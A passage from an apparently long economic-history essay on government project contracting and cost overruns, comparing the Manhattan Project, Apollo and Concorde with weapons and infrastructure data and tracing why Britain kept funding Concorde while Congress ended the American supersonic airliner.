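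The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's plants, had tried most kinds of contract by the early 1960s. James Ramey, one of its commissioners, described the results in *Economy in Government Contracting*. The commission once bought pipe for a large reactor at a fixed price, after asking manufacturers whether they could make it. The manufacturers knew a way to make it, but the process turned out to need more research, and each change meant altering the contract. Much the same happened with parts for a particle accelerator, even though the commission had paid for a feasibility study first.

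Ramey made an exception for first-of-a-kind items that had to meet strict specifications, preferring to reimburse their costs. He also saw a benefit in fixed fees at nuclear plants, because a contractor who could not profit from lower costs had no incentive to skimp on safety.

The commission paid fixed fees to the companies that ran its factories, and looked for other ways to keep costs down. From the early 1950s it had more than one company making the same material. General Electric and DuPont both produced plutonium, and Goodyear and Carbide both produced uranium-235. Accountants and engineers from the commission and the companies met at each plant in turn to compare unit costs and find the less efficient operations. The cost of every main product fell over ten years, though Ramey attributed many of the savings to better technology. Staff at the Oak Ridge gaseous diffusion plant fell from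 around 5,000 in 1958 to about 2,600. The commission estimated its savings for 1963 at more than $95 million, about 3.5 per cent of its yearly operating costs.

This method needs several plants doing the same work, so it could not have helped with the first reactors at Hanford, or with Concorde.

Ramey was wary of incentive fees. If officials could set an accurate target cost, he argued, they might as well agree a fixed price. If they couldn't, the firm might earn a windfall or suffer a loss that had nothing to do with its efforts. He suspected that some jobs fell between these two cases, but the commission had found few of them. A firm running a government-owned factory could also beat its target by neglecting maintenance, leaving the government to pay for repairs later.

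Ramey's best example of a fixed price was the reactor core for nuclear submarines. Manufacturers bid against one another to supply the cores, and the price fell to about a third of what the commission had paid for the first ones. The new cores also lasted at least three times as long, so the cost of each unit of energy fell to about a tenth in ten years. Ramey attributed some of the drop to experience and larger orders, but thought competitive bidding had played a significant part. Manufacturers could risk a fixed price because the industry had already made cores.

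## How far costs exceeded estimates, and how often projects succeeded

The people who approved the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and Concorde had no earlier product to go by, and all three projects cost more than they expected. The size of an overrun depends heavily on how one measures it, because prices rise during a long project and the first estimate and the final bill often cover different things.

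### The three programmes on one basis

In July 1974 Michael Meacher, a junior industry minister, gave Parliament the successive estimates for developing Concorde, both as announced and at 1962 prices (Hansard, 1974). The estimates cover British and French spending together.

| Date of estimate | As announced | At 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
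| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
| End of 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

Concorde's announced cost rose more than sixfold. At 1962 prices it rose about 3.6 times from the middle of the 1962 range. In an answer of January 1969, Benn put Britain's share of the first estimate at £75–85 million. Some accounts give roughly that share, £70 million, as the whole estimate, which makes Concorde look fifteen times over budget. According to Hansard (1969), Britain had spent about £155 million by January 1969, when neither prototype had flown.

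In June of that year Benn broke down the rise that had brought the total to £730 million. He attributed £210 million, or 37 per cent of the rise, to higher pay and prices in both countries, and £40 million, or 7 per cent, to the devaluation of the pound (Hansard, 1969). The other £310–330 million was real growth. Benn put this down partly to changes in the original design and partly to underestimating the time and effort needed, but did not say how much each had added. He could not cost the delays separately, because they followed from the same two causes.

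Concorde's contingency allowance was also too small. According to Hansard (1967), John Stonehouse, answering for the Ministry of Aviation, estimated in February 1967 that development would cost £450 million plus £50 million for contingencies. Little more than two years later, the estimate was £230 million above that total, partly because of inflation and devaluation.

These sums, and therefore the 3.6 figure, cover only development, not building aircraft for sale. When an MP asked Stonehouse what each Concorde would cost if the makers sold 50, 100 or 300, he declined to estimate construction costs. Meacher said in 1974 that there were no comparable early estimates of production costs, profits or losses.

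The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, nearly five times Bush's estimate of $400 million, but the overruns varied widely between plants. The gaseous diffusion plant cost about three times as much to build and equip as engineers had estimated in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*. Building Hanford and running it during the war cost nearly four times their estimate for construction alone, while the heavy water plants cost only about a third more than estimated.

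The cost of the electromagnetic plant rose from $10 million to $478 million, which accounts for almost a third of the project's total increase. The $10 million would have bought 110 separating units, but the engineers had calculated that making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would take at least 22,000. Bush had priced a small plant, warning in his report that it would probably grow during construction, and the Army built an enormous one. The rest of the project cost about 3.6 times what he had allowed for it.

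The $1.89 billion excludes spending after 1945 but includes the full cost of the factories, some of which kept operating for years after the war.

Whether Apollo overran, and by how much, depends on which accounts are used. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, went through NASA's budget submissions to Congress year by year and found $20.6 billion of direct spending on spacecraft, rockets and operations. Buildings, salaries and other overheads added $5.2 billion. Against Webb's $20 billion estimate, the direct costs were 3 per cent over and the $25.8 billion total was 29 per cent over. Including the Gemini flights and the robotic probes raises the overrun to 40 per cent. Other data from the 1970s put Apollo at $19.4 billion, slightly under the estimate. Dreier also found notes of a meeting at which NASA's cost estimators had tried to agree on a figure from "extremely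 sketchy" data, with discrepancies typically of 15 to 20 per cent.

Webb's estimate covered spending to the end of the 1960s, but the $25.8 billion includes flights up to 1972. Three weeks before the first landing, NASA had committed $21.8 billion, only 9 per cent more than he forecast.

| Programme | Estimate at approval | Later figure | Ratio in money of the time | Ratio in constant prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
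| Manhattan Project | $400 million | $1.89 billion | 4.7 | About 4.5 |
| Apollo | $20 billion | $25.8 billion | 1.3 | About 1.2 |
| Concorde (development) | £150–170 million | £1,065 million | 6.7 | 3.6 |

The constant-price ratios for the two American programmes are rough because they rest on consumer prices, which don't cover bombs or rockets. Apollo's cost came closest to its estimate by a wide margin, but Webb had already raised his engineers' figure.

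The American programmes also kept to schedule. The first bomb test came about two weeks after the date by which Bush had thought production likely, and Apollo met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare. Concorde entered service six years late.

### American weapons in the 1950s

Three famous projects are a poor guide to what usually happens. Marshall and Meckling, the RAND economists whom Nelson cited on the difficulty of prediction, studied a larger sample in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962). For each of 22 American aircraft and missiles, they divided the latest estimate of average production cost by the earliest. The mean ratio was 6.5, partly because one missile's estimate had risen 57-fold.

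Two analysts then separately corrected the ratios for inflation and for the number of weapons built. The number built matters because each unit gets cheaper as more are made, and the services usually bought fewer than planned once the price rose. One analyst got a mean ratio of 3.2 and the other 2.4, so costs were on average 220 or 140 per cent above the first estimate.

| Type | Number | Mean ratio, first analyst | Mean ratio, second analyst |
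|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Missiles | 6 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

Technical ambition explains much of the pattern. Marshall and Meckling asked experts how large an advance each weapon required. The mean ratio for production costs was about 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 for medium ones, and between 3.4 and 5.0 for large ones. Concorde's 3.6 falls within the range for large advances, although it measures development costs. Marshall and Meckling found a similar pattern in development costs.

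Among the 22 weapons, the ten with available dates took 50% longer than planned and arrived two years late on average. Most of the 22 fell short of their promised performance in some respect, but usually not by much. The military punished contractors more for missing a performance target than for lateness or high costs, so contractors in difficulty spent more money and time to meet the targets, as Concorde's makers did.

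Another RAND economist, Klein (1962), used about fifty case studies in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* to examine why the first estimates were so poor. Of six then-recent fighters, four ended up with different engines from the ones planned, and three became essentially different aircraft. Only three of 24 weapon projects begun since the Second World War finished with the engine first chosen. Ten of a dozen airborne radars cost several times as much to develop after the first full test as before it, because engineers had to find out why a seemingly finished machine kept breaking down. Klein contrasted this with building a bridge, where engineers know at the start roughly what they will build.

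Harman's *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* (1971) compared weapons of the 1950s with those of the 1960s and found slightly less cost growth in the later group. The Pentagon had moved to incentive contracts in the meantime, which may have helped but may also have led firms to ask for higher targets, as Williamson suspected. The comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### Thousands of projects

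Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has built a database of about 16,000 large projects in 136 countries, most of them ordinary infrastructure. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business, 91.5 per cent of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both. Fewer than one in a hundred finished on budget and on time and delivered the promised benefits. The mean overrun was 62 per cent.

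Cost overruns vary widely by type of project. *How big energy projects get done* gives mean overruns from the database of 120 per cent for nuclear power stations, 75 for hydroelectric dams, 16 for fossil fuel plants, 13 for wind farms and 1 for solar power. Solar and wind farms consist of many copies of the same small machine, so builders learn as they go, whereas each dam or reactor is largely a new design. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports a similar pattern in a separate study by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues of 401 electricity projects, more than three-quarters of which went over budget.

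An average can hide a small number of disasters. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project by how quickly very large overruns become rare. In the formula it uses, the chance of an overrun bigger than x falls in proportion to

1 / x^α

If α is 1, overruns ten times as large are a tenth as common. Each tenfold range of sizes then adds the same amount to the average, so the average never settles, however many projects one collects. Information technology was the only project type with an α of 1 or less. The Arrow–Lind formula for the cost of risk uses the variance, which is infinite when α is 2 or less, so a treasury cannot safely apply it to such projects. In practice, a government can cap its loss by cancelling, and this option is worth most where extreme overruns are most likely.

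Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Critics object that the design is unfinished at that point, so the overrun includes work that clients added later, and that overruns look much smaller when measured from the construction contract. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reply that projects are impossible to compare if their overruns are measured from different starting points. The contract price is a fairer way to judge a builder, but the earlier estimate is the right one for judging who bears the risk, because taxpayers become exposed when the government decides to go ahead.

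### NASA and the Pentagon in 2026

American auditors publish similar figures every year. GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, covered 18 major projects under construction or test. Their development costs were $4.7 billion, or 16 per cent, above a combined baseline of $28.7 billion. The Orion crew capsule, which flew astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, was 51 per cent over its baseline and accounted for $3.5 billion of the excess. The other 17 projects were together about 6 per cent over. A year earlier, GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of the 53 projects in its analysis had caused almost half of all overruns since 2009.

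These numbers are far better than RAND's, but they exclude any cost growth before NASA sets a baseline, which it does only after finishing a preliminary design. NASA also replaces baselines that projects can no longer meet. The Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an aircraft for testing quieter supersonic flight, first flew in October 2025. Its total cost of $902 million is 55 per cent above the original baseline, which GAO uses, and 8 per cent above the one that NASA approved in January 2024.

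Projects also drop off the list. In February 2026 NASA stopped work on a launch tower with no reported overrun, although GAO calculated that the contractor's costs could have exceeded the baseline by more than $100 million. When Orion leaves the list next year, the recorded excess will fall by nearly three-quarters, even if project management has not improved.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives cost data for 72 major Pentagon programmes. Over one year, costs rose on 46 of them by a total of $122 billion, fell on 16 by a total of $47 billion, and did not change on 10. These changes cover only one year and some are due to larger orders, so they are not comparable with Marshall and Meckling's ratios. The assessment records the Army's decision to end the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle it had been developing for more than seven years, as a 62 per cent fall in cost.

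### Why estimates come out too low

Ignorance is the most innocent explanation for the low estimates, and the radar and fighter programmes show that much was unknown. But people who merely lack information should guess too high about as often as too low. Marshall and Meckling recognised this and wrote that the real problem was to explain why so much of the error was bias.

Costs exceed estimates partly because governments tend to choose projects with low estimates. Suppose four teams each propose a machine that will really cost £100 million, each team's estimate is equally likely to be £70 million or £130 million, and the government picks the lowest. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one team estimates £70 million, so the winning estimate averages about £74 million and the average overrun is about £26 million. This happens even though the teams estimate honestly and are right on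 average.

A single proposal can produce the same result. Suppose a machine will cost £100 million and is worth £90 million to the public, but the estimate could be either £70 million or £130 million. The government will approve the machine at the lower estimate and reject it at the higher one. If it approves the machine, the project will therefore run £30 million over its estimate and lose £10 million.

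This effect grows with the uncertainty of the estimates, which fits the large overruns on ambitious weapons. But it can explain only the estimate the government used to approve the project. Concorde's estimates of 1964, 1967 and 1970 were also too low, and the two governments had already chosen it by then, so something else was lowering those estimates.

Optimism is one possible explanation for the overruns. Psychologists call it the planning fallacy when people plan around the smooth course they imagine and ignore how similar work has gone before. Klein thought developers habitually played down reliability problems, which would make estimates too low even without any intent to deceive.

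The other possible explanation is deliberate understatement. Marshall and Meckling pointed out that contractors wanted the military to accept their proposals, and the military wanted the support of the Defense Department and Congress. Under cost-plus contracts, firms lost little money if their estimates were too low. The motive to understate costs continued after approval, since ministers and MPs saw each new Concorde estimate and could still have called for cancellation. None of this proves that anyone at the British Aircraft Corporation or the ministry gave a figure they knew to be false.

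The persistence of cost overruns is evidence against simple ignorance as their cause. Conversable Economist (2021) summarises work by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester on projects from 1927 to 2013, which found that costs exceeded estimates on average in every category, with little change over the period. Estimators who made honest mistakes should have learned from them in 86 years. Optimists might not have, because each team can believe its own project is the exception, so the persistence of overruns doesn't show whether optimism or deceit caused them.

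Apollo is a better test of whether organisations can correct for optimism when they will suffer for being wrong. Webb added a margin to its cost estimate because an overrun might have lost him the support of Congress, and his estimate was the most accurate of the three projects. This suggests that they can, though it is one case, and NASA could cut later flights to save money.

Officials often blame overruns on design changes, and Klein's fighter examples support that explanation. Marshall and Meckling believed that estimators priced a fixed design fairly well and that most of the error came from changes to it. But they did not accept this as an excuse. A government that approves a missile wants a certain range and accuracy by a certain date, so it needs an estimate of what achieving them will cost, including the design changes that engineers will probably have to make.

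Multiplying new estimates by the usual ratio of actual to estimated cost removes the average error but leaves a wide spread around the average. Applying Marshall and Meckling's ratios to Concorde's £160 million estimate would have given £380–510 million, much closer to the 1973 figure of £575 million. Applying them to Webb's $20 billion would have given $48–64 billion, about twice what Apollo cost, and Congress might well have refused to fund it.

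### The case for being wrong

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimates could do good. He argued from a study of eleven projects that people avoid tasks they know to be hard, and that a "Hiding Hand" helps by concealing the difficulties until it is too late to withdraw. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) quotes him as saying that people then, "being stuck with them, attack willy-nilly the unsuspected difficulties", and sometimes succeed.

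For this to justify an underestimate, the benefits must also turn out larger than forecast. Suppose a project is forecast to cost £100 million and bring in £120 million, but ends up costing £160 million. It was worth starting only if the benefits rose above £160 million.

Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the Hiding Hand on a much larger sample than Hirschman's. They found that such rescues were rare and that most projects with higher costs than expected also had lower benefits than expected. Flyvbjerg replied to critics in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), agreeing that the Hiding Hand exists in some cases but denying Hirschman's claim that it describes the typical project. One critic who had thought the principle untestable now accepted that data could settle it.

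Hirschman's defenders have one good argument left, which is that the data cover only projects that went ahead and so cannot show how many worthwhile ones an accurate estimate would have stopped. Still, the three programmes give his view little support. A higher estimate would probably not have stopped the bomb, given what Conant thought a decisive weapon was worth. Concorde is the one that an accurate estimate might have stopped, and its benefits fell short too.

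### What counts as success

Technical success, staying within budget and recovering costs are separate measures of a project. All three programmes were technical successes, but only Apollo came near its budget. Concorde, the only one meant for sale, was a commercial failure.

Cohen, Noll and Banks, in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, examined six American programmes with civilian uses: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor (which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns), solar cells and synthetic fuels. Linda Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the satellites had produced benefits that justified their costs. She also counted solar cells as a technical success, although they had not yet produced a large industry. They have done so since, so the verdict on a programme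 depends partly on when it is made.

Cohen judged the other four to be failures because the government did not change course when the evidence came in. She did not fault them for losing money, since research produces information, and a programme that shows an idea will not work has done part of its job. Planners had justified the breeder reactor on the grounds that demand for electricity was growing fast, uranium was scarce and the nuclear industry was booming. By 1975 none of this was true, but the government kept trying for another eight years to build a demonstration reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. As its cost rose, officials cut the research that might have been useful later. Subcontractors all over the country worked on the project, which gave many members of Congress a reason to keep it going.

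The success rate of one in six is based on six prominent programmes, and a different six could give a different rate. The American Prospect (1992) argued that political debate focuses on losers such as the supersonic airliner and synthetic fuels, while private investors judge a portfolio by its winners. Admirers of public spending are selective in the opposite direction when they cite Apollo.

Databases have gaps too. Flyvbjerg's includes only completed projects, so it leaves out cancelled ones such as Clinch River. GAO's list of NASA projects is more useful because it includes cancelled ones. Of the 52 projects that ended development between 2007 and 2026, NASA cancelled three, and two more were launched but did not reach orbit. The other 47, about nine in ten, worked at least well enough to fly or begin operating.

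That figure is a poor guide to projects as uncertain as the bomb, because NASA had finished a preliminary design of nearly all 52 before it committed to them. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Concorde all produced working machines, so they don't show what taxpayers lose when a government spends on that scale and gets nothing that works. In a recent example, the Pentagon had spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new ground control system for its GPS satellites by late 2025, and the Air Force's head of procurement recommended cancelling it.

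## Why Concorde was continued and the American supersonic airliner was stopped

A government can limit its loss on a failing project by cancelling it, but Britain and France made that very difficult when they signed the Concorde treaty in November 1962. Its seven short articles set no maximum cost, no date for a review and no terms on which either country could leave. British ministers spent most of the next twelve years looking for a way out and never found one they were willing to use. The United States began its own supersonic airliner in 1963, and Congress voted to end it in 1971.

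### A treaty with no exit

The British left out an exit clause on purpose. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating as Minister of Aviation, told Christopher Benjamin, an official in his office, that nobody could begin something so big with the French "on the assumption that you are going to stop". Benjamin repeated the remark in 1998 at a seminar of former ministers, officials and engineers, whose proceedings Owen edited. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the British expected the French to be the ones to back out. Aubrey Jones, who had suggested a joint project to the French in 1959 as Minister of Supply, was tired of seeing the Treasury cancel aircraft and thought it would find a shared one harder to stop. A joint project with no exit clause made either government less likely to abandon Concorde, but it also meant that taxpayers would have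 to keep paying if the project went badly.

The Treasury had doubted the aircraft from the beginning. According to Watkins, in *The Concorde Supersonic Transport*, it had no seat on the committee that recommended a supersonic airliner in 1959. Nick Gardner, who later produced the government's estimates of the development cost, did not remember any economists on the committee either. He told the 1998 seminar that no economic appraisal had ever shown any chance of recovering that cost.

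In November 1962 R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported to the Cabinet that most members of a committee studying the plan to build Concorde thought it could not be justified on "normal expectations of an economic return". BOAC would have preferred to wait and order whichever supersonic aircraft looked like the winner. Butler told his colleagues he thought they would go ahead and regret it. Sir Peter Baldwin, who worked in the Cabinet secretariat, recalled that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying he would not allow President de Gaulle to do it alone.

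The Treasury lost because it argued about money with people who wanted Concorde for other reasons. In *A Treaty too Far?*, Johnman and Lynch (2002) conclude that political and technological motives overrode economic ones in both countries. M. J. Michell, who later worked on Concorde at the Department of Trade and Industry, thought that a strong motive in 1962 was Britain's wish to gain favour with France as it tried to join the European Economic Community (EEC), and that the yearly sums were never large enough to be decisive. The committee had expected Britain's spending to peak at about £12 million a year.

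The commitment also grew while officials were drafting it. In July 1962 the draft agreement covered only further feasibility studies, which the Treasury had limited to £50,000. By early November the draft covered the design of an aircraft, and the treaty signed on 29 November covered production as well.

### The threat of damages

The Conservative Cabinet reviewed Concorde in June 1964 and decided that withdrawal was not politically feasible. Labour won the election that October and, ten days after taking office, announced that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently. Roy Jenkins, the new Minister of Aviation, had learned on his third day in the job that senior ministers planned to cancel it. They had made the decision without consulting him or the French.

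France refused to stop work on Concorde. The British government's law officers advised that if France sued at the International Court of Justice, Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million. Denza, who did the research behind the figure, explained that Britain would have had to pay for the losses its withdrawal caused. Britain would still have paid half the bill for the aircraft, while France would have got all the credit. In January 1965 Jenkins told the Commons that Britain would stand by the treaty.

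Jenkins came to believe that the clumsy announcement had saved Concorde. Some French ministers had deep doubts about the project, and he thought Britain could have arranged "a quiet funeral" by approaching them privately. He also heard strong hints, which he could not verify, that France would have given way if Britain had held out a little longer. Handel Davies, who was close to the French officials at the time, had no doubt that they meant to go to court. But Michell gathered many years later that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose, so the British government may have kept paying for Concorde to avoid a lawsuit it would probably have won.

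In June 1966 Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, advised Harold Wilson, the prime minister, that the economic case for withdrawing from Concorde was stronger than ever. Britain's share of the development cost might reach £250 million, and sales of 150 aircraft would recover at most £35 million of that. Trend thought future agreements of this kind should include a cost ceiling.

In January 1968 the Cabinet considered the choice in figures. Cancelling would save about £200 million. It would also cost £50 million in payments to British firms, and the court might award France as much as £200 million. If p is the chance of losing that much in court, the average saving in millions of pounds is

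200 − 50 − 200p

Cancelling would therefore save money on average if the chance of the court awarding damages was below 75 per cent. The minutes record no probability, only the Attorney-General's advice that the court could be expected to award damages. Some ministers wanted to cancel anyway, because the savings would come at once and the damages perhaps three years later. Others objected that this amounted to "raising a forced loan from the French".

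The Cabinet decided to wait until 1969, although this would cost another £100 million. The Attorney-General, Sir Elwyn Jones, had advised that Britain would have legal grounds to leave if the aircraft was clearly not viable by then. Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, therefore sought to agree commercial conditions with the French, and in September 1968 the two governments exchanged letters stating that they would judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* uses Cabinet papers to show that by the end of 1969 the two governments disagreed about what the letters meant. Britain thought they allowed it to cancel an uneconomic aircraft, while France wanted to continue whatever the cost. Both prototypes had flown that spring and airlines still held 74 options, so it would have been difficult to persuade a court that the project had failed.

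### Advice the Cabinet did not see

Edward Heath's Conservative government took office in June 1970. Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, used the National Archives to trace what officials told its ministers that summer. A Ministry of Technology paper stated that "Concorde is not an economic project" and that scrapping it would save around £150 million. It added that cancellation might improve the balance of payments, because workers would move to industries that exported more. Board of Trade officials told their minister to argue for cancellation, since airlines could fly Concorde only with a subsidy. The Foreign Office thought withdrawing would do little harm to negotiations to join the EEC.

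The Cabinet saw little of this advice. Geoffrey Rippon, the Minister of Technology, had been a junior aviation minister when Concorde began and still supported it. He told his colleagues that it was "too early" for a conclusive judgement and stressed the importance of keeping France friendly. Michael Noble, the President of the Board of Trade, circulated a paper that avoided the question of whether to continue.

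The law officers now put the possible damages anywhere between £40 million and £230 million. In September Trend reported that, even on the most favourable assumptions, the government would lose the money it had still to spend as well as what it had already spent. A half-finished project should be judged on whether it will recover its remaining costs, and Concorde failed that test. The Cabinet still decided to continue at least until it had the results of flight tests due in March 1971.

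Heath complained that nobody in government could weigh such questions across departments, and in 1971 he set up the Central Policy Review Staff to do it. Its head, Lord Rothschild, began his paper that November, "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." Even so, he advised the Cabinet to continue for political reasons. In February the government had rescued Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, from bankruptcy, and the EEC negotiations were under way. Kelsey thinks Heath might have cancelled Concorde in 1970 if he had been given the full case then. Labour might also have cancelled it if it had won that year's election. The Labour minister Barbara Castle wrote in her diary that most of the Cabinet thought it impossible to cancel before the election but wanted to do so immediately afterwards.

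### What stopping would have cost in 1974

Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973. A joint committee of British and French officials later concluded that the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared. When Labour returned to office in March 1974, Benn published his department's figures. His table, printed in Hansard (1974), shows what each option would cost the British public between April 1974 and April 1978, at January 1974 prices. The lower figure in each range applies if the makers sold all but two of the aircraft, and the higher figure applies if they sold only the nine already on order.

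| Option | Britain's share of the programme | Including British Airways' investment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop production | £80 million | £80 million |
| Finish 16 aircraft | £115–155 million | £205–245 million |
| Build 19, with larger fuel tanks | £130–200 million | £220–290 million |
| Build four a year, with full further development | £300–400 million | £390–490 million |
| Follow the manufacturers' plan for 60 aircraft by the end of 1981 | £295–425 million | £385–515 million |

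By then Britain had spent £405 million on development. The table excludes this money because Britain could not recover it whether it stopped or continued. Finishing the 16 aircraft would cost between £35 million and £75 million more than stopping. This range understates the cost because it counts payments from British Airways, which the state owned, as income. Including the airline's £90 million investment raises the difference to between £125 million and £165 million. On these figures, a minister should have voted to finish only if the aircraft had other benefits worth that much.

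Building more aircraft would have added to the loss, since each would sell below cost. Benn put Britain's share of the production loss at £200–225 million for 16 aircraft and £260–300 million for 35. Each extra aircraft would therefore have cost British taxpayers another £3–4 million.

The table leaves out interest, British Airways' operating losses and most of the help that airlines might need before they would buy Concorde. Including them would have weakened the case for finishing the aircraft. According to Sakade, British Airways expected to lose £110 million over ten years of flying it.

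Some of the costs of stopping are missing too. Lord Beswick, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said the £80 million covered payments to contractors, redundancy money and unemployment benefit (Hansard, 1974). Bristol Polytechnic had estimated that cancellation would cost the Bristol area another £67 million in lost income tax, social security payments and knock-on effects. That estimate probably counts some benefits twice, and it depends on workers struggling to find new jobs. Concorde supported up to 21,000 jobs, 9,000 of them in Bristol, but a group of officials reported in April 1974 that the aircraft industry had plenty of other work and would be largely unaffected by cancellation.

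The biggest omission was the damages Britain might have owed France for cancelling. With a possible award of £200 million, finishing the 16 aircraft was cheaper only if Britain had at least a 63 per cent chance of losing the case. That threshold uses the narrower of the two cost gaps that include British Airways' investment, and the wider one raises it to 83 per cent. The decision therefore depended heavily on how ministers expected a court to rule. Britain had a better defence in 1974 than in 1964, because French officials had by then agreed that the market had virtually disappeared.

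Denis Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Cabinet on 21 March that the economic case for cancellation was overwhelming. Elwyn-Jones, now Lord Chancellor, warned of the political cost of breaking a treaty. In May the Cabinet agreed to seek France's consent to cancel. Wilson, now prime minister again, asked his French counterpart, Jacques Chirac, how France would respond if Britain proposed abandoning the aircraft, and Chirac said it would refuse. France wanted to build three more. On 19 July Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing agreed to finish the 16 aircraft and make no further commitment. Ken Binning, then the British official in charge of Concorde, said the decision took them 15 minutes.

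### The Concorde fallacy

Concorde has given its name to the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. The biologists Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle used the example of Concorde in 1976 to criticise the idea that animals which have put more effort into their young should be less willing to desert them. They argued that natural selection should favour animals that respond to what they can still gain. In 1980 Dawkins and Jane Brockmann reported that digger wasps seemed to make the mistake. When two wasps fought over a burrow stocked with prey, how long each fought depended on how much prey she had brought herself, although the winner would get all of it. The wasps may have been unable to tell how much the burrow held.

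The evidence that people let past spending influence their decisions is stronger. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported in 1985 that theatre-goers who had paid full price for a season ticket went to more plays in the first half of the season than those randomly given a discount. They also asked people whether to spend a last $1 million on a radar-evading aircraft when a rival already had a better one. Of those told that the project was 90 per cent complete, 85 per cent said yes, compared with 17 per cent of those told nothing about earlier spending. In 1999 Arkes and Peter Ayton argued that animals and young children were less prone to the error than adults, who learn a rule against waste and apply it too widely. But in 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and people waiting for a reward were less likely to give up the longer they had already waited, even when the remaining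 wait was the same.

In the House of Lords in April 1974, Lord Thomas, who had worked in the airline business, committed the sunk-cost fallacy when he said it would be wrong to cancel Concorde and have "nothing at all to show for the multi-million pounds" already spent. Lord Wynne-Jones, a chemist, said the government should judge the next step on its economic merits, "neglecting entirely what has been done in the past".

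In the Cabinet papers that Owen, Kelsey and Sakade quote, ministers seldom argued as Lord Thomas did. They worried about being sued, jobs in Bristol, the future of the aircraft industry and getting into the EEC. These concerns were about the future, even if ministers gave some of them too much weight. Benn, who fought hardest for Concorde in 1974, represented a Bristol constituency.

Ministers did more damage by repeatedly putting off the decision. In 1968 they postponed it to 1969, and in 1970 they waited for flight tests. Michell remembered a constant feeling that all would be well if the project could get over "the next hump". Waiting makes sense if new information could change the decision. But by September 1970 Trend had already reported that continuing would lose money even on the best assumptions, so good flight tests could not have made Concorde profitable.

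Historians disagree about whether Britain's fear of damages was justified. Johnman and Lynch write that in 1964 cancelling seemed likely to cost more than continuing. Sakade argues that continuing cost Britain more than the damages would have. That is probably true if the damages had stayed near £200 million, because Britain's total bill reached about £880 million, though later inflation enlarged that figure. But Denza pointed out that the potential damages rose with the cost of the aircraft. If France had finished Concorde alone and the court had charged Britain half the cost, cancelling would have saved little.

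### The American airliner

President Kennedy announced the American programme on 5 June 1963 because Concorde seemed to threaten American aircraft makers. Unlike the Anglo-French treaty, his plan limited government spending, to $750 million. This was to cover 75 per cent of the cost, and the manufacturers would pay the rest. Boeing and Lockheed competed to design the airframe, and General Electric and Pratt & Whitney the engines. The companies prepared their first designs at their own expense. Boeing won at the end of 1966 with a design for a larger and faster aircraft than Concorde.

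TIME's *Aircraft* quotes the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, William McKee, calling the contract one of the toughest ever written and warning Boeing and General Electric that they would "lose a hell of a lot of money" if they did the job badly. The government was to earn back its investment from sales. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, calculated that taxpayers would break even after 300 aircraft and make about $1 billion more after 500. Airlines had reserved only 122. If each of the first 300 had repaid the same amount, 122 sales would have returned about 40 per cent of the government's money. The manufacturers shared the loss if the project failed, but the state carried most of the risk of weak demand, as it did with Concorde.

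The American market forecasts were no more encouraging than Britain's. Kennedy's proposal used estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, but according to *Advice and Dissent* (2019) the institute had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Even the companies bidding for the work could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets.

By 1971 the government, the manufacturers and the airlines had committed about $1 billion to the American airliner. The industry association said the work needed another $300 million over the next two years, while Gizmodo puts the cost of getting two prototypes into the air at $500 million or more. President Nixon wanted to continue, but in March both houses of Congress voted against further funding. The Senate vote was 51 to 46, so a switch by three senators would have reversed it.

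Congress could stop the American airliner by refusing the next payment, and no foreign government could sue. To cancel Concorde, British ministers would have had to break a treaty with France and face the French government's response. Boeing also had no prototype, while Concorde had been flying for two years. Horwitch lists the American programme's problems as technical trouble, poor economics, doubts about management, and growing worries over noise, the sonic boom and the ozone layer. He thinks it remarkable that the programme lasted as long as it did.

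Kelsey adds that the United States, having just landed men on the Moon, could give up its supersonic airliner without much loss of pride. Britain had fewer such achievements, and in 1974 Benn told the Cabinet that Concorde was the only British product "supremely better than anything else on offer in the world".

The vote in Congress did not help Concorde. Airlines had reserved places in the queue partly because they feared that competitors would fly faster, and they had less to fear once the American aircraft had been cancelled.

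### Who paid for Concorde

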